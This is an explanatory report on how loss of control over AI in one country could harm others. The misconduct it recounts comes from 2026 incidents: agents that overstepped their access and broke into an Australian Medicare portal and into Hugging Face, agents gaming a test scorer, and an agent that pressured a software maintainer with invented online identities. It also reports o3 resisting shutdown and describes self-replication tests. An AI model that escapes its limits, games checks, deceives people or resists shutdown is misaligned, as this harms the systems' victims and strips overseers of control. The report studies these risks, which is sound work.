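# Loss of control over advanced AI in rival states and the danger to other countries

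## What does it mean for a state to lose control of its AI?

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. In a mild case, a program ignores an instruction and does some damage before its user shuts it down. In the most severe case, nobody can stop the system. A country that develops advanced AI can try to prevent this at home, but it has little say over how carefully a rival works. If it makes its own AI safe and a rival does not, is it still in danger?

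The United States and China are the usual example because they lead in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The question applies equally to other pairs of rivals, and to the many countries that have no frontier AI of their own but could be harmed by someone else's.

An early version of the worry concerned only China. In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that Beijing's haste could end in disaster, and cited the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident as a precedent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) extended the worry to every state, arguing that any state that loses control of an AI in a hurried bid for superiority puts the security of all states at risk. (Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses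 people in nearly every field.) The paper also proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, under which states deter one another's dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed on a channel for AI incidents, and the Chinese account of the meeting included the line "AI must be kept under human control", according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The American account used "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". The Trump administration now uses that phrase for advanced AI in general, as does VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so in an official American text it may refer to quite ordinary systems.

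It is less clear what would count as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wondered whether the agreed text defines the word, and suggested a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash might qualify. Any of these could happen even if every AI system involved did what its operator wanted.

### The technical terms

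A trained AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which set how strongly each unit in the network influences the next. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A stolen copy works as well as the original, and the owner cannot recall it. Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models, and nobody can recall them.

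An AI agent is a system that takes actions by itself, for example on computers and networks, to complete a task. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) notes that agents might augment or even replace human actors. An agent with access to a server or a payment account can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has no effect until a person follows it. People therefore have less time to step in before an agent's failure does harm.

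Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It can arise in training, when a system learns an aim that produces the right behaviour on the training tasks but not in new situations. A misaligned system is defective, but its operator still has control of it if they can switch it off. A rogue AI is worse because it acts outside anyone's authority and resists or escapes correction.

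### How published definitions differ

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as occurring when human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). The paper defines loss of control as a system departing from its authorised limits to the point where the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results.

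An agent might get into the control system of a power grid, where an engineer notices it and cuts it off before anything fails. This case arguably fits RAND's wording, because oversight did not constrain the agent and the consequences could have been catastrophic. It does not fit IST's, because the operator could still act. A government's choice of definition could therefore determine whether it reports the event to its neighbours.

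Whether a state has lost control of its AI also depends on whose control counts. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report reserved the term "loss of control" for systems "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Gruetzemacher (2026) bases a plan for incident response on the 2026 edition's definition, which also requires that no one is in control. This condition matters between rival states. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights, the developer has lost control of that copy, but the thieves have gained it. Under the Safety Report's definition this is theft, not loss of control, unless the thieves later lose control of the copy too.

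Other definitions are much looser. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that would include failures that happen every day.

Diplomatic statements about human control often concern who makes decisions rather than whether anyone can stop an AI system. In 2024 the United States and China agreed on the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After the two countries' leaders met in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they wanted people involved in all military decisions made with AI. A state could keep both promises while a company on its territory failed to stop an agent that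 had no military purpose.

### Three grades

The broad definitions cover trivial cases as well as terrible ones, so they need a scale. The most developed one comes from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive and uncontrolled behaviour in AI. Its paper *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 of these described the outcome concretely enough to estimate the harm. The paper plotted the 12 by severity (how many people the event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and used the result to define three grades of loss of control.

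**Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain. In one real case, a coding system wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses, a figure Stix and colleagues took from a US government assessment of national-level threats and adjusted for inflation. They do not count Deviation as loss of control proper, because none of the 12 scenarios fell below that limit.

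**Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and can be contained only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios are of this kind. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and work at hospitals and ports slows drastically. Staff take systems offline and the AI resists removal, but they eventually recover after a long time.

**Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, and the remaining four scenarios all end in human extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues outline one way extinction could happen, in which an AI hacks humanoid robots and uses them to spread biological weapons.

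The scale has weaknesses that matter for other countries. The $1.4 billion threshold reflects what would count as a national event in the United States, but a far smaller loss could be a national emergency in a small economy. More seriously, Stix and colleagues had nothing better than the same cost estimate to use for both axes, so persistence has no independent measure. A system that had copied itself to servers in several countries but done nothing yet would look harmless by cost, although it might be very hard to remove. They do acknowledge that people can lose control gradually, before the damage occurs, and that the moment of loss can be hard to identify.

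Even so, the grades help clarify the claim that one state's loss of control endangers all. For Strict loss of control, the claim is true by definition, since human extinction would kill people in every country. Stix and colleagues observe that events in a single country could start such a catastrophe, which gives every nation a selfish reason to care about its neighbours' precautions. For Bounded loss of control, whether the claim holds is an empirical question. Some events would stay within one region or one country's networks and others would spread further, depending on how the harm travels.

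All of these scenarios involve an identifiable event, but a state can also lose control gradually without one. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's distinction between active loss, in which the system undermines human control, and passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. For example, if an army without automated command would lose to one that has it, each step towards automation looks sensible, and after enough steps no officer can switch the system off without leaving the country open to attack. Stix and colleagues leave gradual disempowerment out of their scale because its outcomes are too uncertain for them to estimate the cost.

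### Accident, misuse, attack and political breakdown

Loss of control differs from related risks in whose purpose the AI is carrying out. In misuse, a person directs a system to do harm and the system does it. A criminal who has an agent break into a bank, for example, is in full control of the agent. According to a summary on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the 2026 International AI Safety Report makes the same distinction, listing loss of control among malfunctions and putting misuse in a separate category.

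A deliberate AI attack by a state is a form of misuse, because a government orders it. Threats and bargaining may work on that government, since it can call off the attack. They are less likely to help when a government has lost control of a system, because it may be unable to stop the damage even if it wants to as much as the victims do.

The categories overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues point to ChaosGPT, an agent whose user instructed it to cause harm. It achieved nothing, but a far more capable agent ordered to survive and spread would begin as misuse and become loss of control once its user could no longer stop it. The same applies to a cyberweapon that a state launches deliberately but that goes on to attack systems nobody meant it to attack.

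Political instability is different from losing control of an AI, though it can lead to it. In a coup or a succession struggle, ministries stop responding, inspectors lose their authority, and rival factions may both claim the right to command the same laboratory. The AI may still obey whoever holds the passwords, but the people who would notice a fault or order a shutdown may be absent or afraid to report bad news. A stable government can fail in this way too. Drexel and Kelley wrote that a flawed design and operators' mistakes caused the Chernobyl accident, and that the authorities made it worse by mishandling the crisis.

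An accident involving one state's AI may look identical to an attack to the country it affects. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, said it was unclear how the American and Chinese governments would assure each other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into either country's sensitive infrastructure.

### Why the state answers for a company's failure

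Saying that a state has lost control of its AI is usually shorthand, because private companies build many of the leading systems and a failure would most likely begin inside one of them or with one of its customers. This has already happened on a small scale. In 2026 OpenAI, a private American laboratory, acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Earlier that year, in February, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had written that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control did not exist.

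Other governments would still turn to the state. Only the state can compel a company on its territory to shut a system down, open its records or admit foreign investigators. A rival may also doubt that the company acted alone, especially where laboratories work closely with the armed forces, and will want a denial from the government, which can be held to its word. Governments have also begun to claim this responsibility. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents beside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) points out. California law requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control. The US-China incident channel also runs between the two governments.

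Somani and colleagues found that detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited checking by outsiders. The government that has to explain an event to its neighbours may therefore know less about it than the developer's engineers, and may learn of it late.

### What a secured state would need

To test whether safety at home is enough, we can imagine a "secured state" that keeps its own AI systems reliably under control and safe from theft. This would require at least alignment, containment and protection of the weights, and RAND recommends work on all three.

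Alignment means that the state's systems pursue what their developers and users intend, in new situations as well as familiar ones. Current methods do not achieve this. Hendrycks and colleagues judge that safeguards on current systems are only partly reliable, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that no combination of existing methods eliminates failures entirely. Even perfect alignment would not be enough, since complex machines also break down for reasons unrelated to their goals.

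To contain a system in those cases, operators must be able to confine it, notice when it goes wrong and stop it. In experiments by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, OpenAI's model o3 interfered with a shutdown script in 79 of 100 initial trials to continue its task. Clearer instructions to allow the shutdown reduced the interference but did not end it for some models. The tests were contrived and used a model from 2025. They show that a shutdown command within the system's reach is a poor safeguard, but not that cutting the power would fail to stop a system. According to RAND's study, containment may also come too late if a system has gained significant resources before anybody detects it.

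Protecting a model's weights keeps it from being run where its owner's safeguards do not apply. A model's good behaviour offers little protection if thieves can copy the model and retrain it for other purposes. Open-weight models fail this condition as soon as they are published, so a state whose companies release highly capable ones has not secured them, however good its defences against spies.

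No country is known to have achieved all this. The United States plainly had not in 2026, given what OpenAI's agents did. A country that did achieve it would have trouble proving it. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) says in its summary that a "completely safe world" is highly implausible and impossible to verify credibly, because a record without incidents does not rule out undiscovered faults.

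The assumption is generous, but it covers only the state's own AI. A country could meet every condition and still run its hospitals, ports and banks on networks that a foreign AI system can reach.

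## Has an AI that escaped its developer's control already crossed borders?

An AI outside its developer's control has already crossed a border, though the damage so far has been small. On 18 June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government data portal. Nobody in Australia noticed, and OpenAI took 83 days to tell them. In July about 700 of the company's agents took part in a far larger attack on Hugging Face, whose website lets developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face is also an American firm, so this attack is a weaker example of harm crossing a border, but it shows that a developer can take a long time to recognise its own agents' work.

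### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, kept a separate website where researchers could look up statistics. In an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an Information Age account based on emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare statistics site. When the site refused some of its requests, the agent found a way round the refusal and opened non-public files.

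OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* explains that the portal held no individual's private or financial data. The harm was therefore slight, but the time the news took to reach anyone who could act on it is more troubling.

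The dates below are Australian. The breach happened early on 19 June there, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
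| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

For up to 54 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. Its security team found the incident while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company began that review only after the larger Hugging Face attack and might never have found the incident otherwise.

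OpenAI knew about the breach for at least another 29 days without telling Australia. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro reported. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later said that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. During those weeks, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The government received formal notice a week later, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

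The Australian government then added a nine-day delay. OpenAI had written to a public tip-off inbox, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. They spent the next few days checking that the flaw was real, and rated the incident "low" in impact. The portal stayed online in the meantime. Australia had set up an AI Safety Institute earlier in the year, but nobody had told it about the incident by 19 September, when someone in a minister's office texted Services Australia to ask whether the agency had contacted the institute. An official channel between governments would bypass the public inbox, but a warning could still take just as long to get from a technical team to ministers.

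Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email. The victim depended entirely on the developer to look for the incident and then admit to it.

### What the Australian inquiries found

Kwon was speaking on 6 October at a Sydney hearing of the parliamentary committee on AI. He apologised and said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

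On 24 September Marles said the agent's contact with three other government websites looked "entirely normal" and involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government sites, some of it non-public. It had also notified more than 100 organisations around the world of security incidents involving misaligned agents. The incidents may range from trivial to serious, but if even a small share of those organisations are outside the United States, the Australian breaches are far from the only cross-border cases.

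More cases may come to light as OpenAI checks its agents' tests from as far back as November 2025. It was spending over US$500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of records.

In the week before the hearing, OpenAI reported another hack faster, alerting the state government of New South Wales within 48 hours. Kwon credited a new system that monitors models during training and sounds an alarm when they use the internet in ways they should not. A company that watches its agents while they run and has decided to report quickly could therefore have avoided the 83-day wait in the Medicare case.

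The government also ordered a rapid review by its own agencies. On 10 November it published 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but withheld the full report. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check the reasoning behind the recommendations. The emails released on 23 November are the most detailed record of the government's response.

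The recommendations quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) are cautious: the government should "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, and officials should explore a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that take no reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. Ministers went further and promised a regulator with power to impose significant penalties, under legislation they plan to introduce in 2027.

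OpenAI is unlikely to face any penalty. Australia's federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics. The planned law would also be much less effective against a foreign developer with no customers or staff in Australia than against a company that wants to do business there.

### The attack on Hugging Face

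OpenAI had several warnings before the July attack. According to its technical report of August 2026, agents in training began leaving one another messages in a shared store of software packages in May. An internal team noticed some of this around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a test of the models' hacking ability and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff took the store offline, tightened the rules, and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet the next day.

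Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, along with credentials and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets.

METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

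Many of the agents had received hacking exercises that were impossible to solve because of a design error. They looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and the investigators concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, described the attack as an offshoot of this wider effort to cheat.

The investigation was narrow. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their report. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report said so. The figures of 1,200 and 700 are best read as good estimates.

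Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. When it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from start to finish but had not determined which model was involved, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe.

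On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to strange activity on the company's own systems. They saw no link to Hugging Face until the following day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and that OpenAI's systems had turned up in its own investigation. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July.

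Hugging Face therefore learned who was responsible four days after its announcement and nine days after the break-in began. That was much faster than in the Australian case, but the conditions were close to ideal. Hugging Face had noticed the attack and described it publicly, and the two companies already did business together and could compare evidence directly.

While Hugging Face, an American company, was still investigating the attack by American AI, it asked frontier AI models to help with the analysis, but their safeguards blocked the work. It instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which it ran on its own computers, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

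OpenAI stopped the hacking tests on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the main model's family. They then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. The agents had meanwhile got deep into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

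### Incidents at other developers

Anthropic, another leading American developer, reviewed 141,006 of its test runs after the Hugging Face attack. It found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, according to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

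In one case, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a software package that ran on 15 computers belonging to people with no connection to the test. Before publishing it, the model had reasoned that this would be an attack if the internet was real, but decided that the environment was staged. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April and Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, so at least one was not made public for three months.

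The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported similar incidents on 4 August, in which agents took unauthorised actions during its cyber tests. IST counts 17 such actions, 15 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who saw through the attempt and refused the code. The AI Security Institute reported no evidence of harm.

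This case complicates the idea that a state answers for its own AI. American companies had built the models, but a British agency was running them and had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against misuse. If the malicious code had spread to a third country, that country's government could reasonably have complained to Britain, the United States, or both.

Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a short Ukrainian report on the Australian breach. The report calls this the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April. Axios reported that Meta has also said one of its models hacked real systems before release. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI agents had probed US government websites, which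 would be a domestic incident.

Among the victims in these cases, only the Australian agencies were clearly in a different country from the developer. IST does not name the three organisations that Claude entered, and the nationality of most of the other victims is also unclear, so the record of cross-border incidents is very incomplete. METR has documented dozens more incidents across major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

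### Why are there so few Chinese cases?

All the developers named so far are American. The best-known Chinese example is milder. Researchers at the technology company Alibaba reported in a paper that, during training, their agent ROME opened a connection to an outside address and used Alibaba's processors to mine cryptocurrency, without instructions to do either. ROME misused Alibaba's own machines, and the researchers did not report a break-in anywhere else.

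One possible explanation is that Chinese developers have had fewer incidents. Most of the American cases arose when companies gave very capable agents difficult hacking exercises with some safeguards switched off. A developer with weaker models or fewer such tests would have fewer opportunities for an incident.

But the cleaner Chinese record could also reflect differences in disclosure. At the start of July 2026 the American record looked almost as clean, although Claude had already broken into a real organisation's systems in April and an OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal in June. Those cases became public because Hugging Face caught an intruder, which prompted OpenAI and Anthropic to search their old records and publish what they found. No comparable event has forced Chinese companies to do the same. Victims are not a dependable source either, since Services Australia noticed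 nothing for 83 days.

The public evidence does not show which explanation is right, and both may be partly true. Less disclosure seems the safer assumption, because the American cases stayed hidden until something forced companies to look. A short list of Chinese incidents is very weak evidence that Chinese systems are under better control.

### How serious were the 2026 incidents?

On Apollo Research's three-grade scale, the Medicare breach is clearly a Deviation, and the others probably are too. IST rates the cases it studied at Level 2 on its 0-to-5 scale. None of them came close to a national emergency.

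The developers did not contain all of them, though. OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. Activity died down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, eight days before the company knew what the agents had done. The METR investigators could not explain why so many runs had ended at once. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the company's software store.

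Almost all the incidents happened in training or testing, where models often run without the safeguards that customers' versions have. In OpenAI's own judgement, the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. This is plausible, and it suggests that the same models would cause less trouble in ordinary use.

The Medicare case is harder to explain away because the agent that entered the Medicare portal had been asked only to find figures on medical spending. In the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases, the agents had been told to hack something and went after the wrong targets. Like them, the Medicare agent lacked the usual safeguards.

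The breach was also unusually easy to forgive, because Australia is a close ally of the United States and its government accepted that it was an accident. Albanese complained to Altman directly, and Kwon flew to Sydney to apologise. None of the known cases involved two rival states, let alone two already in a crisis. If the same agent had opened files on a Chinese ministry's server, and Beijing had found the traces before OpenAI did, an emailed explanation 83 days later would have been much harder to believe.

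## How could loss of control in one country harm others?

Jackson observed in July 2026 that AI incidents had so far done little damage and had largely hurt only those who caused them. A sceptic could argue that this is the general rule, and that when an AI system goes wrong, it damages its owner's data or business and the owner switches it off, leaving people abroad unharmed. The cross-border incidents disclosed since then are only weak evidence against this rule, because they did little harm to their foreign victims.

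Loss of control in one country can seriously harm another only if something carries the harm there, such as a network connection, a copy of the system, a product that foreigners already use, a break in trade or a disease. Each of these routes depends on different conditions, so the sceptic may be right about only some of them.

### Two precedents from ordinary software

On 27 June 2017 hackers released a destructive program, now called NotPetya, through an update to a Ukrainian accounting package. The American and British governments blamed Russia's armed forces. The target was Ukraine, but foreign companies with offices there also used the package, and within hours NotPetya spread from those offices to their worldwide networks. It halted port terminals belonging to the Danish shipping company Maersk, which put its losses at up to $300 million. A White House estimate put the total damage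 at more than $10 billion. NotPetya also reached Russia, where it hit the state oil company Rosneft.

The second case was an accident. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries lost the use of their systems. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated that the largest American companies alone lost $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but repairs took days because staff had to fix many of the machines by hand. China had little disruption because few organisations there used CrowdStrike.

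An AI agent that finds one route blocked can look for another, as the agent in the Medicare case did. NotPetya and CrowdStrike's update did not adapt to resistance. NotPetya had a fixed set of ways into a computer, so a network that had closed them all was safe. The update did nothing to stop anyone removing it.

In other respects the precedents make AI look more dangerous than it is. NotPetya was a small program that ran on almost any Windows computer, and its creators designed it to spread and destroy. A frontier model needs expensive hardware, and an agent that exceeds its instructions may have no reason to destroy anything.

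### Intrusion into foreign networks

The most direct route is over the internet. An agent could go beyond its task, find a weakness in a foreign computer system and break in. To do serious harm, it must reach something important, such as the controls of a power station, and damage it before the developer or the victim steps in. The agents in the 2026 incidents got as far as the break-in. Whether an agent could go on to do such harm depends on its skill and the defences it meets.

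The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured AI models' hacking skill since 2023, when the best models completed fewer than 9% of its apprentice-level tasks. It now also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over an entire simulated company network, called The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The attack has 32 steps and would take human experts around 20 hours. By May, Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and had also become the first model to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

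The Last Ones was a weakly defended network. On 1 December AISI published results for a much harder one, Zero Energy, which had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its research systems in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

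The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a Windows feature that protects passwords was off for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Security software was running, but no person or AI was responding to intrusions. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore warned against concluding from the result that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

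Criminals and spies already use AI agents against real defences. ARTEX, a free program that appeared in July 2026, takes a goal from its operator and has AI agents plan and carry out the attack. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft has seen Chinese and North Korean state groups using it. In one attack, an agent went from searching public code for login secrets to taking data from a cloud store in five minutes. But ARTEX does not conceal its activity. The NCSC finds that tools of this kind are easier to detect because they generate heavy traffic, though it expects this may change.

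Conspicuous activity helps defenders only if someone is monitoring for it, and Services Australia noticed nothing. The developer can interrupt the chain of events by denying an agent internet access or by monitoring what it does online. Without the developer's cooperation, the potential victim can disconnect systems that don't need to be online, fix known flaws within hours, and practise isolating an infected system while essential services continue.

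So the sceptic is already wrong about reach here, though right so far about damage. That may be largely because the agents of 2026 were mostly looking for information and better test scores, and had no reason to wreck anything. The result on the industrial control system suggests that lack of skill would not stop an agent that did have a reason, at least against a target as poorly defended as the simulation.

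### Copies of the system on computers abroad

An agent that breaks into a foreign computer usually still runs on its developer's machines, where the developer can stop it. But if it copies its weights and supporting software to a machine elsewhere, the copy can keep running after the original is shut down. To do this, the agent must get the weights, find a computer powerful enough to run them, break into or rent that computer, and start the copy. The copies become hard to remove only if they make more copies before anyone finds them.

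An AI agent might copy itself without having anything like a survival instinct. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an automated process periodically shuts services down to free up resources. An agent that had to keep a service running in those conditions might copy itself just to complete its task.

AISI tests the separate steps of self-replication with a set of tasks called RepliBench, which include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI cautions that the tasks are simplified and that models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The models did best at the early steps, obtaining money and computing power,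 and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. AISI adds that a model that fails some of the tasks probably cannot replicate, but that passing them all would not show that a model can do them in sequence.

A newer paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), did test the sequence by having agents try to break into a computer, copy a model onto it and get the copy running. Excluding attempts in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded 6% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded 81% of the time. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they installed those of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba.

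Qwen models could copy themselves. The best one succeeded in 33% of attempts and needed only one high-end processor. In a separate run, it received a single instruction on a machine in Canada and copied itself from there to the United States, then to Finland and then to India, without human help. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

Those computers were very easy targets. Each had one simple flaw, no defences, an accessible login, and the processors and disk space to run the model. The agents also knew each computer's address. Air and colleagues think finding such machines on the open internet would probably be the main obstacle.

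If a copy of a model makes *n* attempts to copy itself to suitable computers before somebody removes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it leaves *n* × *p* new copies on average. The number of copies grows only if that product is above 1. A larger Qwen model's success rate fell to 6% by the third computer in a chain, so each copy would need about 17 attempts. At 30 to 60 minutes each, it could make them within a day, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 figure that Air and colleagues quote. Growth is therefore limited less by time than by the scarcity of suitable computers and the effect of real defences on the 6% success rate.

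The models best at hacking are probably also the hardest to copy, because they need the most hardware and their developers guard the weights. Small open-weight models can run in many more places but are worse at hacking. Opus 4.6 got around this by installing a different model instead of a copy of itself, but the model that then spread was weaker.

To stop copies of an AI from spreading, developers can protect its weights, cloud companies can check who rents their processors, and owners of large computers can look for unexplained transfers and workloads. Once copies have spread, someone has to find and disable every one, including those in countries whose governments may not want to help.

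No one has reported a system spreading this way outside a test, and AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously in its evaluations up to late 2025. But Air and colleagues cite a study in which over half the models tested tried to copy themselves when under pressure to keep a service running. The sceptic's argument is stronger for now, but it depends partly on a shortage of suitable computers, and that shortage is easing as capable models shrink and powerful processors become more common.

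### Flawed models already in use elsewhere

A faulty AI system could harm other countries without breaking into their computer networks if their hospitals, banks and ministries have already installed it. For example, a developer could release a model with an undiscovered flaw, and companies abroad could build products on it. The flaw might then appear in a situation that the tests did not cover. The harm would go beyond scattered mistakes only if many users depended on the same model for something important and could not quickly replace it.

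The danger to other countries depends heavily on how users access the model. If they connect to it through a cloud service, the developer can change it for everyone at once. One bad update could then cause failures in dozens of countries within minutes, much as CrowdStrike's did, but the developer can also reverse it quickly. With an open-weight model, each user runs a separate copy, so no single update can break every copy on the same day, but no one can repair them all either. AISI also points out that users can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals.

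Both kinds of model can also do harm through other people's software. An agent that writes or publishes code may introduce a fault and pass it to the code's users, who have never heard of the agent. Claude Mythos 5's malicious package reached 15 computers this way.

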